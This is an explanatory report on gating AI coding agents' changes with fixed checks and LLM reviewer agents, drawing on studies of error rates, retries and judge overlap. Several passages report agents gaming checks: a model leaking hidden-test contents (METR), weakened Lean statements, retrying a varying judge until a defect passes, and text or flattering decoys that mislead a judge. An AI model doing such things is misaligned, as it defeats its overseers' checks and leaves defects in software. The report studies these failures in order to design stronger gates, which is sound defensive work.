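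Hidden tests and combined tests added to the visible set are two natural remedies. Adding combined tests cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it on the compiler by 25 points. Hidden tests work only if the model cannot find out what they contain. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. The cheating included code in interim submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests.

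### What a proof checker accepts

A proof covers every input, but someone still has to write the statement it proves. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) audited three projects, including one of their own, in which agents had translated mathematical texts into Lean, a language whose kernel checks proofs. A language model judged whether each formal statement implied the original claim. By that measure, 42 percent of the statements in their own project diverged from the source even though Lean had accepted them, as did 25 percent and 18 percent in the other two.

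Some formal statements covered only one part of a multi-part definition. Others added an assumption missing from the textbook, which made the theorem easier to prove but less useful. In one case, the textbook's claim applied to matrices of any size, but the agent proved it only for sizes one to seven, as seven separate theorems.

Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the model's verdicts. They agreed with all ten verdicts that a statement was faithful and with eight of the ten that a statement was divergent. If the model was wrong at the same rate throughout, the 42 percent would fall to about 34 percent, though ten verdicts are a small sample to base a correction on. The 25 percent figure is less informative because the "original" for nearly all of that project's statements was the project's own description of its code.

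Proofs about programs have the same weak point, although the audit did not cover software. An agent that cannot prove a tax calculation correct for every order could add the assumption that the order includes no gift card, and the kernel would accept the proof of this weaker statement. Someone who knows the tax rules therefore has to read the statement and its assumptions, which are usually far shorter than the code and the proof together.

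### When a rule blocks sound work

METR looked for false blocks by having maintainers review 31 changes that the benchmark's tests had rejected. The changes covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for one of those issues. People had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests, so an ordinary suite may well block valid fixes more often. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because their author wrote them to validate one particular change. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the specification never mentions.

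Cruder rules can block harmless changes and let risky ones through. A ban on all mocks also blocks a test that uses a stand-in to avoid charging a real credit card. A 500-line limit blocks a large but harmless automatic renaming, and it gives an agent a reason to split one risky change into three that nobody reviews together.

Chen and Cheng forbid their agents to change sound code to satisfy a faulty gate. Someone corrects the gate or the rule behind it instead, so that the gate's mistake doesn't spread into the software. An agent told only to make the build pass will tend to change the code even when the gate is wrong. It needs a way to report that a rule looks wrong, and a person needs to answer quickly enough for the report to be useful.

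### Which rules to keep

A rule that never fires may guard against a mistake agents no longer make, or it may be broken. Chen and Cheng found gates in their own pipeline that passed only because the set of files they scanned had silently shrunk. They now keep samples of bad code that each checker must reject and good code it must accept, and they confirm that each checker scans the intended files in real runs. If a gate cannot run, the pipeline records it as skipped and does not report an overall pass.

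How often a rule fires is a poor measure of its value. Between March and August 2026, the pipeline recorded 216,148 violations of its code rules, but it counted each unrepaired violation again on every run. The total covered only 1,748 distinct combinations of rule and file. Six of the eight rules with the most violations concerned testing conventions, including the labels that tests carry for reports. A rule that catches one lost customer field a year may be worth more than all six. To assess a rule's value, a team can sample blocked changes, separate the sound from the defective, and ask what harm each defect would have done and whether another gate would have stopped it.

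New rules can begin as advisory. Chen and Cheng make a rule blocking once it has run in actual use without false alarms. They keep it even when it no longer catches anything, because the next model may repeat an old mistake, and remove it only when the situation it covers no longer exists. That policy makes sense for a rule that runs in milliseconds and doesn't block good changes. If a rule keeps blocking good changes and nobody can state it more precisely, the team should make it advisory and leave the blocking decision to a reviewer that can consider context.

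## Gates judged by an agent: how they work and how accurate they are

A team can predict a path rule's mistakes by reading the rule, but can't do the same with a reviewing agent. How often the agent errs depends on what it can read and run, how it verifies suspected problems, and how the pipeline turns its findings into a pass or a block.

### From reading a change to reaching a verdict

The simplest reviewer receives only the diff, which is the lines a change adds and removes, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most early attempts at automated review worked this way. This method is fast, but the reviewer misses how the change affects code elsewhere. If an agent renames a field in the shop's order records, the diff can look correct while the invoice program, in a file the reviewer never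 opens, still uses the old name.

Trębacz and colleagues, who built the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. With this access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer that can run code can test a suspicion, for example by running the tax calculation on an order with a gift card and checking the result.

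The reviewer also needs to know what the change is for. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a reviewer that compares the stated intent of a change with the actual edit. In Anthropic's insurance example, the reviewer objects to a page that requests claim data every time it redraws. The code works, but the plan in plan.md requires the page to store the data for reuse because the older system behind it limits requests. A reviewer that saw only the diff would have no grounds for this objection.

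In Anthropic's Code Review, parallel agents each look for a different class of problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, a verification step then checks each suspected bug against what the code does. The system removes duplicates and labels each remaining finding as Important (fix before merging), Nit (minor) or Pre-existing (a bug that was there before the change). A team can redefine these labels in a file called REVIEW.md. The team can also use the file to require evidence, such as a file and line citation for any claim about behaviour, so that agents don't infer what a function does from its name.

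A program needs findings in a fixed format to turn them into a decision. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* has the model give each finding a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model also judges whether the whole patch is correct and gives a confidence score for that judgment. A short script could block any change that has a finding of priority 0 or 1 with a confidence above 0.8. Meta's system for low-risk changes also uses a confidence threshold. A similar agent can judge single actions, such as a command that another agent proposes to run. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex posts only findings of the two most serious priorities on GitHub.

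Neither company's reviewer blocks a merge by default. Anthropic's always reports a "neutral" result to GitHub, but it also publishes a count of findings at each severity. A team's own CI can block the merge if the Important count is above zero, and the Claude Code team blocks on open findings in its own pipeline. A team that blocks on the count has to decide what happens when there isn't one, because a review that crashes or times out also ends as neutral, and a carelessly written script would treat it as a clean review.

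### When a finding is worth raising

A reviewer that reports every suspicion finds more bugs and wastes more of people's time. Trębacz and colleagues describe the balance they want with a formula for the value of raising a finding:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the reviewer estimates a 50 percent chance that the new tax function mishandles gift cards. Checking the finding would take 15 minutes, and repairing the damage after release would take 600. A wrong finding wastes another 30 minutes through needless edits and lost trust. Raising the finding therefore saves an expected 0.5 × 600 − 15 − 0.5 × 30 = 270 minutes. At a 5 percent chance, the expected saving is 0.05 × 600 − 15 − 0.95 × 30 = −13.5 minutes, so the reviewer should not raise it. The two options break even at about 7 percent.

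How likely a bug must be before it is worth raising depends on the stakes. If the suspected bug could delete customer records and take 36,000 minutes to repair, the finding is worth raising once there is about a one in 800 chance that the bug is real. A typo in a code comment may not be worth mentioning even when the reviewer is certain, because reading the finding takes more time than the typo will ever waste.

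A false alarm does more harm when it blocks a change. If wrongly blocking a tax fix would add 300 minutes of delay and rework, the break-even point rises from 7 percent to 35 percent, assuming the author would have acted on a comment anyway. A finding with a 20 percent chance of being right then justifies a comment but not a block. Checking can also take less time if another agent checks the findings first and passes on only those that hold up. OpenAI tolerates over-sensitive checks when it trains coding models, but not in the reviewer it gives to developers.

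The formula is useful only if the confidence scores are calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the findings scored 0.8 turn out to be right. Someone has to check a sample to establish this, which is slow. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired for the purpose found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had dismissed Codex's comments on her own code as wrong, then found after an hour of digging that they were right.

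The formula also leaves out bugs that the reviewer never suspects. OpenAI accepted lower recall (the share of real defects that a reviewer finds) because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report from daily use

By December 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was reading every change in the company's internal repositories. Trębacz and colleagues report that it commented on 36 percent of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors edited the code after 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes.

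The comments on Codex's changes may have been wrong more often, or people may take less care with code they didn't write. The figures don't show which explanation is right. An edit also doesn't prove that the comment was correct, because authors often had Codex make the edit, and accepting a doubtful suggestion can be quicker than refuting it. The 36 percent figure doesn't measure how many defects were in the other 64 percent of changes.

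OpenAI also tested how much computation a review needs. It collected problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, then had the current reviewer look for them with smaller and smaller token budgets. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems using a small fraction of the tokens that had been spent writing the code. But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Cutting the review budget is therefore riskier for a team whose agents write most of its code. The test included only problems that someone had already found, so it could not measure how many others every reviewer had missed.

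Those results came from GPT-5.1-Codex, and OpenAI has since changed how its reviewer learns a team's conventions. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) describes rules that a team writes in a repository file and the reviewer applies and cites. One of OpenAI's own rules protects the name of an internal notification. Renaming it looks harmless, and the code still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notifications.

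In OpenAI's test of this feature, reviewers with rules found 98 percent of the planted violations, while the baseline found 58.3 percent. The model could therefore catch much of what the baseline missed once somebody had written down the local knowledge. The test also included safe changes that resembled violations, but Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate for them and says broad rules easily created noise in OpenAI's own repositories. The rules that worked best covered a small part of the code and named a safe alternative. OpenAI still describes the reviewer as an addition to tests and required approvals.

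After Anthropic introduced Code Review, the share of its changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent, according to figures the company published in March 2026. Code Review reported problems in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change, and in 31 percent of changes shorter than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. It flagged a single-line edit that looked routine but would have broken the login check for a live service. The engineer who wrote the edit said they would have missed the problem.

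The rise to 54 percent measures how often the reviewer comments. A reviewer that made one true but trivial remark on every change would reach 100 percent, and the figure would also rise if the code got worse. Anthropic adds that engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but engineers could ignore a wrong finding, or tell an agent to "fix" it, without marking it as incorrect. Neither company has published the share of defective changes that the reviewer let through, which is the most important number for a gate.

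### Tests on changes with known defects

To measure false passes, researchers need changes whose defects they already know. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 agent-written changes meant to fix issues in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR also used. Stronger tests, followed by a check of every label, classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The experiment therefore measures what a reviewing agent adds after a change has passed a test suite.

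Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the issue text and the whole repository and run code, but had no internet access.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes passed (of 55) | Correct changes blocked (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
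| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting passed 45 percent of the wrong changes, though most settings blocked only 6 to 11 percent of the correct ones. Higher effort levels helped, but for Opus nearly all the gain came between low and medium. In some reviews at low and medium effort, the model skipped its reasoning step, and it passed the change every time it did so.

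Such a gate can still be worth having. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 16.7 percent of the Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. Of 1,000 such changes, Opus at medium effort would stop about 88 of the 167 wrong ones, along with 48 sound ones. This would reduce the share of wrong changes among those that went through from 16.7 percent to about 9 percent, for roughly $95 in model costs.

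The true false-pass rate may be lower, because the stronger tests sometimes check behaviour that the issue did not require. A language model reviewed the 55 wrong changes and judged that 32 had failed a test of behaviour the issue did not require. It judged the behaviour definitely required for only six, and Opus at medium or high effort passed one of those. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Some of Django's real fixes were probably in the models' training data, and Opus passed wrong changes more often when it could recall the fix.

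In 111 of the 290 reviews that passed a wrong change, the reviewer's written feedback described the defect that made the change wrong. The reviewer's instructions were to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional fault that mattered, and it wrongly decided that these defects didn't matter. A team that stores only the verdict loses this information. A team could send a change to a person whenever the feedback describes a functional fault, even if the reviewer passed the change, but it would have to find out how often the feedback describes such faults in sound changes.

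Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a system that uses AI to review every submission, so they had a commercial reason to hope for better numbers than these.

Other tests have found the opposite balance of errors. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed computer chip designs in matched pairs, one correct and one faulty. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected 2 to 59 percent of the correct ones, depending on the model. An error rate from one kind of code is therefore a poor guide to another. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that a small change in the prompt's wording, such as a firmer instruction to ignore efficiency, can shift both kinds of error. Text inside the change under review, such as a comment that declares the code safe,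 can also mislead the model.

### Whether a different model should review

A model that reviews its own code may repeat its own misreading or be too lenient on code that resembles its own. The largest dataset on this possible leniency comes from *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), which identified 248,641 public pull requests that AI products had both written and reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product did both, as when GitHub's Copilot reviewed its own code.

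The data do not show reviewers favouring their own product. Four products had enough reviews of both their own changes and other products' changes to compare. Three of them left 58 to 65 percent more comments, on average, on their own changes. Copilot, for example, averaged 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on those of other products. The fourth, Codex, averaged almost the same number on both.

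They also don't show that reviewers are stricter with their own product. A minority of heavily commented changes accounts for most of the difference, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the two groups by size, programming language or project. If people give Copilot larger tasks in projects where Copilot also reviews, its own changes will attract more comments. Nobody checked whether the comments were right. Copilot can also run several models, and two products can share one, so a product reviewing its own changes may not be a model reviewing its own code. The study is a good record of who reviews whose changes, but it can't settle whether models review their own code more leniently.

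Experiments that control which model wrote the work being judged find that models are somewhat lenient towards their own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models that graded answers to coding problems favoured their own, particularly when they recognised them. Part of such a preference can be legitimate, because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model that prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one may be right.

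Having a different model review code doesn't guarantee a better review. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and then review those solutions. The reviewer could not run code, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

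| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts, so a same-model review can be useful. But it made Claude's drafts worse, repairing 3 programs and breaking 13 that had worked. The model that wrote better code for these problems was also the more useful reviewer. The reviewer could do this damage because it was able to replace the code. If it had only reported its objections, someone could have tested them before changing anything.

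Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the pieces were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Reviews in a fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than reviews in the session where the model had written the work, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. That difference is small enough to be chance. Using a fresh session takes little effort and is still sensible, but a team shouldn't expect much from it alone.

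Using a different model doesn't remove the need for a specification either, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues. If nobody wrote down that tax applies to the discounted price, two models from rival companies may both accept the shop's old calculation.

### Different verdicts on the same change

Comparisons between models are easy to misread because the same model can give different results from one run to the next. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes two models reviewing the same commit, where one reported four problems with the installation process that the other did not report. The models had different permissions and budgets, and each reviewed the commit only once, so a second run of the other model might have found the same problems.

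A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Even with that randomness set to zero, its output can vary because the servers running it can introduce small differences. An agent also chooses which files to open, and a slightly different choice early on can lead it to read different code.

How much an agent's judgments vary between runs depends on the model and on what it has to decide. In *VeeReview* (2026), an open model with 32 billion parameters scored 19 pull requests three times each under identical conditions, and gave only 5 of them the same overall score all three times. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat 20 of its reviews at high effort, and none of its pass-or-fail verdicts changed. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16 percent.

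An agent can also reach the same verdict on every run while reporting different findings. The security company Snyk ran several models five times each on the same code for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Of the models' findings that Snyk's own scanner had also reported, 85 percent appeared in all five runs. Of their additional findings, only 14 percent appeared in all five, and half appeared just once. Snyk sells the scanner used as the reference, and some of the additional findings may be real bugs that it missed. Either way, a developer's list of things to fix would depend partly on the run.

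Because a reviewer's verdict can vary between runs, an agent that can request new reviews may get past the gate by retrying. Suppose a reviewer catches a certain defect in 80 percent of runs, and the runs are independent. An agent that submits the unchanged code up to three times, and needs only one pass, gets the defect through about 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). To prevent this, the pipeline can keep each finding open until someone fixes or rejects it, even if a later run doesn't report it.

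Running several reviews and blocking a change if any of them objects catches more defects, but it also blocks more sound changes. Three independent reviews that each block 6 percent of sound changes would together block about 17 percent. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tries a compromise in which a model combines the reports from several runs into a single review. When a change is reviewed again during repair, each run can also raise new trivial points. To limit this, Anthropic suggests an instruction in REVIEW.md to report only Important findings after the first review.

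Error rates vary so much with the model, the prompt and the code that a team has to measure its own. This is easiest while the gate is advisory, because a false block doesn't delay anyone. The reviewer comments on real changes, and the pipeline records which ones the gate would have blocked. The team can also run the reviewer several times on the same changes to see how often its verdict changes, and include old changes that were later reverted to see how often it catches them. The team also needs to check a sample of the changes that the reviewer passed, because developers' reactions to comments can't reveal a defect that the reviewer never mentioned.

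An advisory gate still affects what people do. Trębacz said that some developers at OpenAI had begun to rely on the reviewer as their check, and warned that people could take its thumbs-up to mean code was safe to deploy. If people read less carefully after a clean review, a false pass can do harm even though the reviewer cannot approve anything.

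## Choosing and combining the two kinds of gate

A team that knows what errors its gates make can decide which conditions to check with fixed code and which to give to a judge, the model behind an agent-judged gate. The table compares the two kinds of gate, assuming the judge can open the whole repository and run code.

| | Deterministic gate | Agent-judged gate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of intent | Only what someone wrote down as a rule, type or test | Can compare the change with its task description or plan, if it receives them |
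| Repeatability | Same verdict every time in the same environment | Verdicts can vary between runs, and lists of findings vary more |
| Cost per run | Usually a few cents or less, and no tokens | 0.2 to 12 cents in the Django experiment; $15 to $25 for Anthropic's Code Review |
| Upkeep | People write, correct and retire each rule | People maintain the instructions and measure errors again after each change of model or prompt |
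| Ease of audit | Anyone can read the rule and rerun it | A log can show the input, model and verdict, but a rerun may give another verdict |
| Typical false pass | Code that passes every test but misreads the requirement | A defect that the judge overlooks or considers unimportant |
| Typical false block | A harmless change that breaks the letter of a rule | A sound change that the judge misunderstands |

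Maintaining an agent judge may take more work than a team expects, because a new model can shift its errors toward wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had models decide whether an agent's proposed actions, such as shell commands, should go ahead. Claude Sonnet 5 let through 95 of 560 dangerous actions and flagged 4 of 379 safe ones. The older Sonnet 4.6, under slightly different conditions, let through only 21 dangerous actions but flagged 76 safe ones. The model can also change without anyone choosing to change it. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log of each call. A team should record that field for every verdict.

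### Choosing a gate for each condition

The first step is to write the condition as a sentence and ask what evidence would prove a violation. "Only the payments team can approve edits to the payments folder" can be checked with a list of changed files and a list of approvers, so it should be a path rule. "Tax applies to the discounted price" can be enforced with a test or a pair of types. No such evidence exists for "The change does only what the task required", because a program can't always distinguish a useful extra edit from an unwanted one, so that condition should go to a judge.

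A program is usually the better choice for conditions it can check. *Checkstyle+* (2025) cites a comparison in which linters were more accurate and reliable overall than language models at enforcing style rules. The models did better on rules that depended on context, such as what a piece of code means.

A commenter on Sung (2026) suggested in *LLM reviewers are useful, but some PR checks should stay deterministic* that teams also consider whether they can tolerate a check that misses different things on each run. When someone finds a gap in a rule, adding another rule closes it permanently. An agent judge might flag a change that gives the CI system new permissions, then miss an identical change the next day. Teams should therefore use a rule for conditions with severe consequences, even if the rule is crude.

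Many conditions have an exact part and a part that needs judgement, and a team can separate them. Sung gives the example of a change to the files that instruct coding agents. Fixed code can detect a change to such a file and hold it for review, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether the new instructions are safe.

### Turning recurring findings into rules

A judge's findings are a good source of new rules. If a judge keeps reporting business logic that reads the system clock, someone can write a check for that call, as Chen and Cheng did. The judge then has one less thing to look for, and the check will catch the call on every run, which the judge may not.

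Some recurring findings are hard to state exactly, but a team can still write them down as instructions for the judge. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied a system they built for this at the Japanese company GA technologies. The system hides a comment that a human reviewer left on an old change and has a model review the same change up to three times. If the model raises the same point unaided, the team doesn't need a rule. Otherwise, a model drafts a rule from the comment, which a reviewing agent can consult on later changes.

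Over 65 days, 464 such rules were in repositories where the reviewing agent ran at least once. The agent cited 259 of them, and 94 led to a recorded code change. An uncited rule may still be useful, since the situation it covers might not have come up. Frequent citation doesn't prove a rule is useful either. Asada and colleagues read the comments that cited any of 12 rules, and in one group of 79 comments, 45 requested no change.

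The drafting model also added a lot that wasn't in the original human discussion. Later comments relied on 56 clauses from those 12 rules, but only 2 appeared explicitly in that discussion and 16 had no counterpart there. Someone should compare each draft with the comment it came from before the judge starts using it. The additions may still help. On ten constructed changes that each contained a problem, a model fully described the problem in 3 cases with no guidance, 8 with the original comment and 10 with the drafted rule, although the difference between 8 and 10 could be chance.

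Before deploying a rule, the system checked that the reviewer would comment when it should, but didn't check for unwarranted comments. A team copying this method can test for them by including a few changes that need no comment.

### How much a second gate adds

A second gate is useful to the extent that it catches defects the first one misses. Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which 50 are defective, and its tests block 30 of the defective changes (60 percent) and none of the sound ones. Of the 970 changes that pass, 20 (2.1 percent) are defective.

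The team then adds a judge that would catch 25 of the 50 defective changes on its own. It also blocks 95 of the 950 sound ones. The benefit depends on which 25 defective changes it catches.

| | Judge's errors are unrelated to the tests' | Judge shares the tests' blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Catches among the 30 defects the tests also catch | 15 | 21 |
| Catches among the 20 defects the tests miss | 10 | 4 |
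| Defective changes that pass both gates | 10 | 16 |
| Defective share of all passing changes | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Sound changes blocked per additional defect caught | 9.5 | 24 |

One of the two judges catches half of the defects that the tests miss and the other catches a fifth, although they look equally good when measured alone. The second judge is worth using as a blocking gate only if a released defect does the team more harm than about 24 false blocks.

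Yang measured this kind of overlap on the 560 dangerous actions, using a list of 174 text patterns as one gate and language models as the others. The patterns missed 13.4 percent of the actions and one of the models missed 10.5 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same action about 1.4 percent of the time (0.134 × 0.105), and the observed figure was 1.3 percent. By the same calculation, two models that each missed 10.5 percent would both miss the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but the observed figure was 5.2 percent. Pairing models from different companies brought no clear improvement.

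These were single actions, not code changes, and nobody was adapting attacks to get past the gates. The project had also developed the patterns partly on the same data. The patterns missed 53 percent of a separate set of cloud and CI actions that they did not target. The data are too few to prove that the patterns' errors and the models' errors are unrelated, and the errors overlapped more on another team's collection of risky commands. Even so, a team that already has one judge should usually check whether it is missing a fixed gate before it adds a second judge.

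Improving one gate can also leave the combination no better. Yang added patterns for cloud services, which cut the pattern gate's misses by a fifth, but at least one of the judges was already stopping each additional action that the new patterns caught.

LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026) warns about having one model write both the code and the tests. If that model is also the judge, tests may complement it less well than text patterns do. To estimate how often the tests and the judge miss the same defects, a team can run the judge on past defects that got through the tests and count how many it catches.

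### How retries change the result

The example assumes one review per change, but retries weaken even an accurate judge. If its runs are independent and it wrongly passes a given defect 10 percent of the time, the defect has a 41 percent chance of getting through in five tries (1 − 0.9⁵). With five tries per change, the judge that catches half of the 20 remaining defects would block fewer than one of them on average (20 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.6).

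Real judges are probably less random than this. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews, Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict each time. If a judge always overlooks the same tenth of defects and catches the rest, an agent gains nothing by resubmitting unchanged code. But agents usually edit the code between tries, and an edit can remove whatever the judge noticed without removing the defect. Fixed gates have a similar weakness, since an agent can keep editing until its code satisfies the wording of the rule.

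Retries also let through sound changes that the judge wrongly rejected at first. If the judge wrongly blocks each sound change 10 percent of the time, independently on each try, a single retry reduces the false blocks from 95 to about 10, but also reduces the defects caught from 10 to 5. Requiring two objections before a block has the same effect, and some teams will want that trade-off. Either way, the pipeline, not the agent, should set the number of tries.

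### The order of gates and a third verdict

Fixed gates usually run first so that the judge reads only changes that build and pass their tests. In the example, the judge reads 970 changes instead of 1,000, which at $20 a review saves only $600 out of $20,000. A team that cares more about waiting time could run the tests and the review in parallel. Order matters more while an agent is still writing the code, because its early attempts fail often and a failed build takes little compute to detect.

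A judge should not be able to overrule a fixed gate, whichever runs first. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) had a model combine conflicting edits and checked the results with both a program and a judge. The judge accepted four of the five results that failed the program's structural check, although the code could not be parsed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) applies the same principle to a system that repeatedly edits another agent's instructions. Four fixed checks run before the judge sees an edit, including one for added text that tells the agent to run commands, and the judge cannot overrule a rejection. In about 50 rounds of editing, the fixed gates rejected or reversed 13 edits, although that count doesn't show how many the judge would have stopped anyway.

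Fixed code can also decide what the judge reads. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), rules select the files to review and the criteria for each one, and the model then looks for problems. The system used 5 to 15 times fewer tokens than general coding agents and scored higher on a code review benchmark with all six models tested.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a third verdict, inconclusive, for when a gate has too little evidence to pass or block an agent. After someone changes the agent's prompt or model, the method has it attempt a task many times. Suppose the agent must succeed at least 85 percent of the time, and it succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts. The observed rate is 90 percent, but the verdict is inconclusive because the 95 percent confidence interval, about 79 to 96 percent, includes 85 percent. With 180 successes in 200 attempts, the interval starts just above 85 percent, so the agent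 passes. If the whole interval were below 85 percent, the agent would fail. The gate deploys an agent that passes, blocks one that fails and sends an inconclusive case to a person. It also calls a person if the tests exercised too little of the agent's behaviour.

A code change gets a few reviews at most, so a team has to adapt this idea. In the simplest version, a person reviews a change whenever the judge objects. In the example with unrelated errors, a person would read 105 changes, which would take 17.5 hours at ten minutes each. Reading all 970 would take about 162 hours.

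Running the judge three times and calling a person whenever the verdicts differ can create more work. If each run independently objects to 10 percent of sound changes, the three verdicts will differ on 27 percent of them. People would then have to read more than 250 sound changes.

The third verdict also complicates accuracy figures. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review. It missed 1.4 percent of the dangerous actions if those referrals count as caught, far fewer than any other judge in the main comparison, and 9.8 percent if they count as missed, just below the next judge's 10.9 percent. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A referral stops a defect only if someone reads it, so a team should report both figures unless it knows that a person handles every referral. Bhardwaj's tool gives an inconclusive result its own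 exit code, which a CI system can treat as a warning, but if the pipeline then continues, the undecided case has passed.

A gate that crashes also leaves the pipeline without a verdict. The fixed gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) let an agent's action proceed if the gate fails, to avoid new false blocks. That is sensible when the agent is rewording a help page, but a command that deletes customer records should wait for a person to review it.

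The script that reads the judge's findings can also limit each verdict to a few permitted actions, such as commenting, blocking or calling in a person. The web-hosting company Vercel allows its classifier only two actions. If approval isn't permitted, a misleading comment in the code can still keep the judge from objecting, but it can't make the judge merge the change or skip the tests.

### Whether a model can make the final decision

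Some practitioners want fixed code to make nearly every decision about what moves forward. *Deterministic Code in the Loop*, from the newsletter ctoadvisor, would have the model reason and leave decisions to code, except where a company has knowingly accepted the risk of letting the model decide and can justify it. A model may give two different answers to the same question, which is hard to explain to an auditor in healthcare or finance. With a coded rule, the company can show the auditor the rule and its full history of changes.

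An experiment in *Local-First RSI* (2026) supports this caution, at least for small models. The system proposed edits to an agent and kept those that a gate accepted. The proposals included decoys, some worded to flatter a judge. A fixed gate, which compared the agent's output with a stored reference, kept none of the 11 decoys. A 32-billion-parameter model acting as the judge kept 8, and it failed to select the one real improvement in all three runs. The fixed gate was also cheaper each time. The paper describes a judge as more defensible in systems that use large cloud models.

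The opposing argument is that rules cannot check whether code does what was intended. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found that generated code could pass a project's whole test suite without containing the intended fix or feature when nobody had added tests for it. Two doctoral students had to inspect the code by hand to find these cases.

*JAMS* (2026) uses both tests and a judge to catch programs that cheat. An agent writes programs that are supposed to consult a language model before choosing among several options, but some cheat, for example by always picking the longest option. Tests check each program's behavior but can miss a trick that only real inputs trigger. A judge from a different model family reads the code for such tricks, without seeing the program's score or the agent's reasoning. The judge may miss subtle numerical effects, which the tests can catch. Together,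 the two checks rejected every cheating program from an earlier trial and still admitted general-purpose ones.

The two positions are closer than they look, because "the code decides" can describe very different arrangements. Suppose a script blocks any change with a serious finding and merges the rest. An auditor can read that policy, but its result depends on whether the judge reports a finding. If the tests miss a defect and the judge doesn't report it, the script merges the change. Putting the decision in code makes the threshold visible but doesn't make the judge's findings more reliable. A team that cannot accept the judge's false passes needs a better test for that kind of defect or a person to read the change.

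### Mixed pipelines at Spotify and Stripe

Spotify added a judge to its fixed gates and later removed the judge. Its background agent, Honk, carries out migrations, such as replacing an old library call across thousands of components. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes the gates as of December 2025. The agent can call a verification tool without knowing which checks the tool runs. Fixed code selects the checks based on the repository's contents, and they return only the most relevant error messages so that long logs don't fill the agent's context. All the relevant checks run again before the agent opens a pull request, and the agent can't open it if any check fails.

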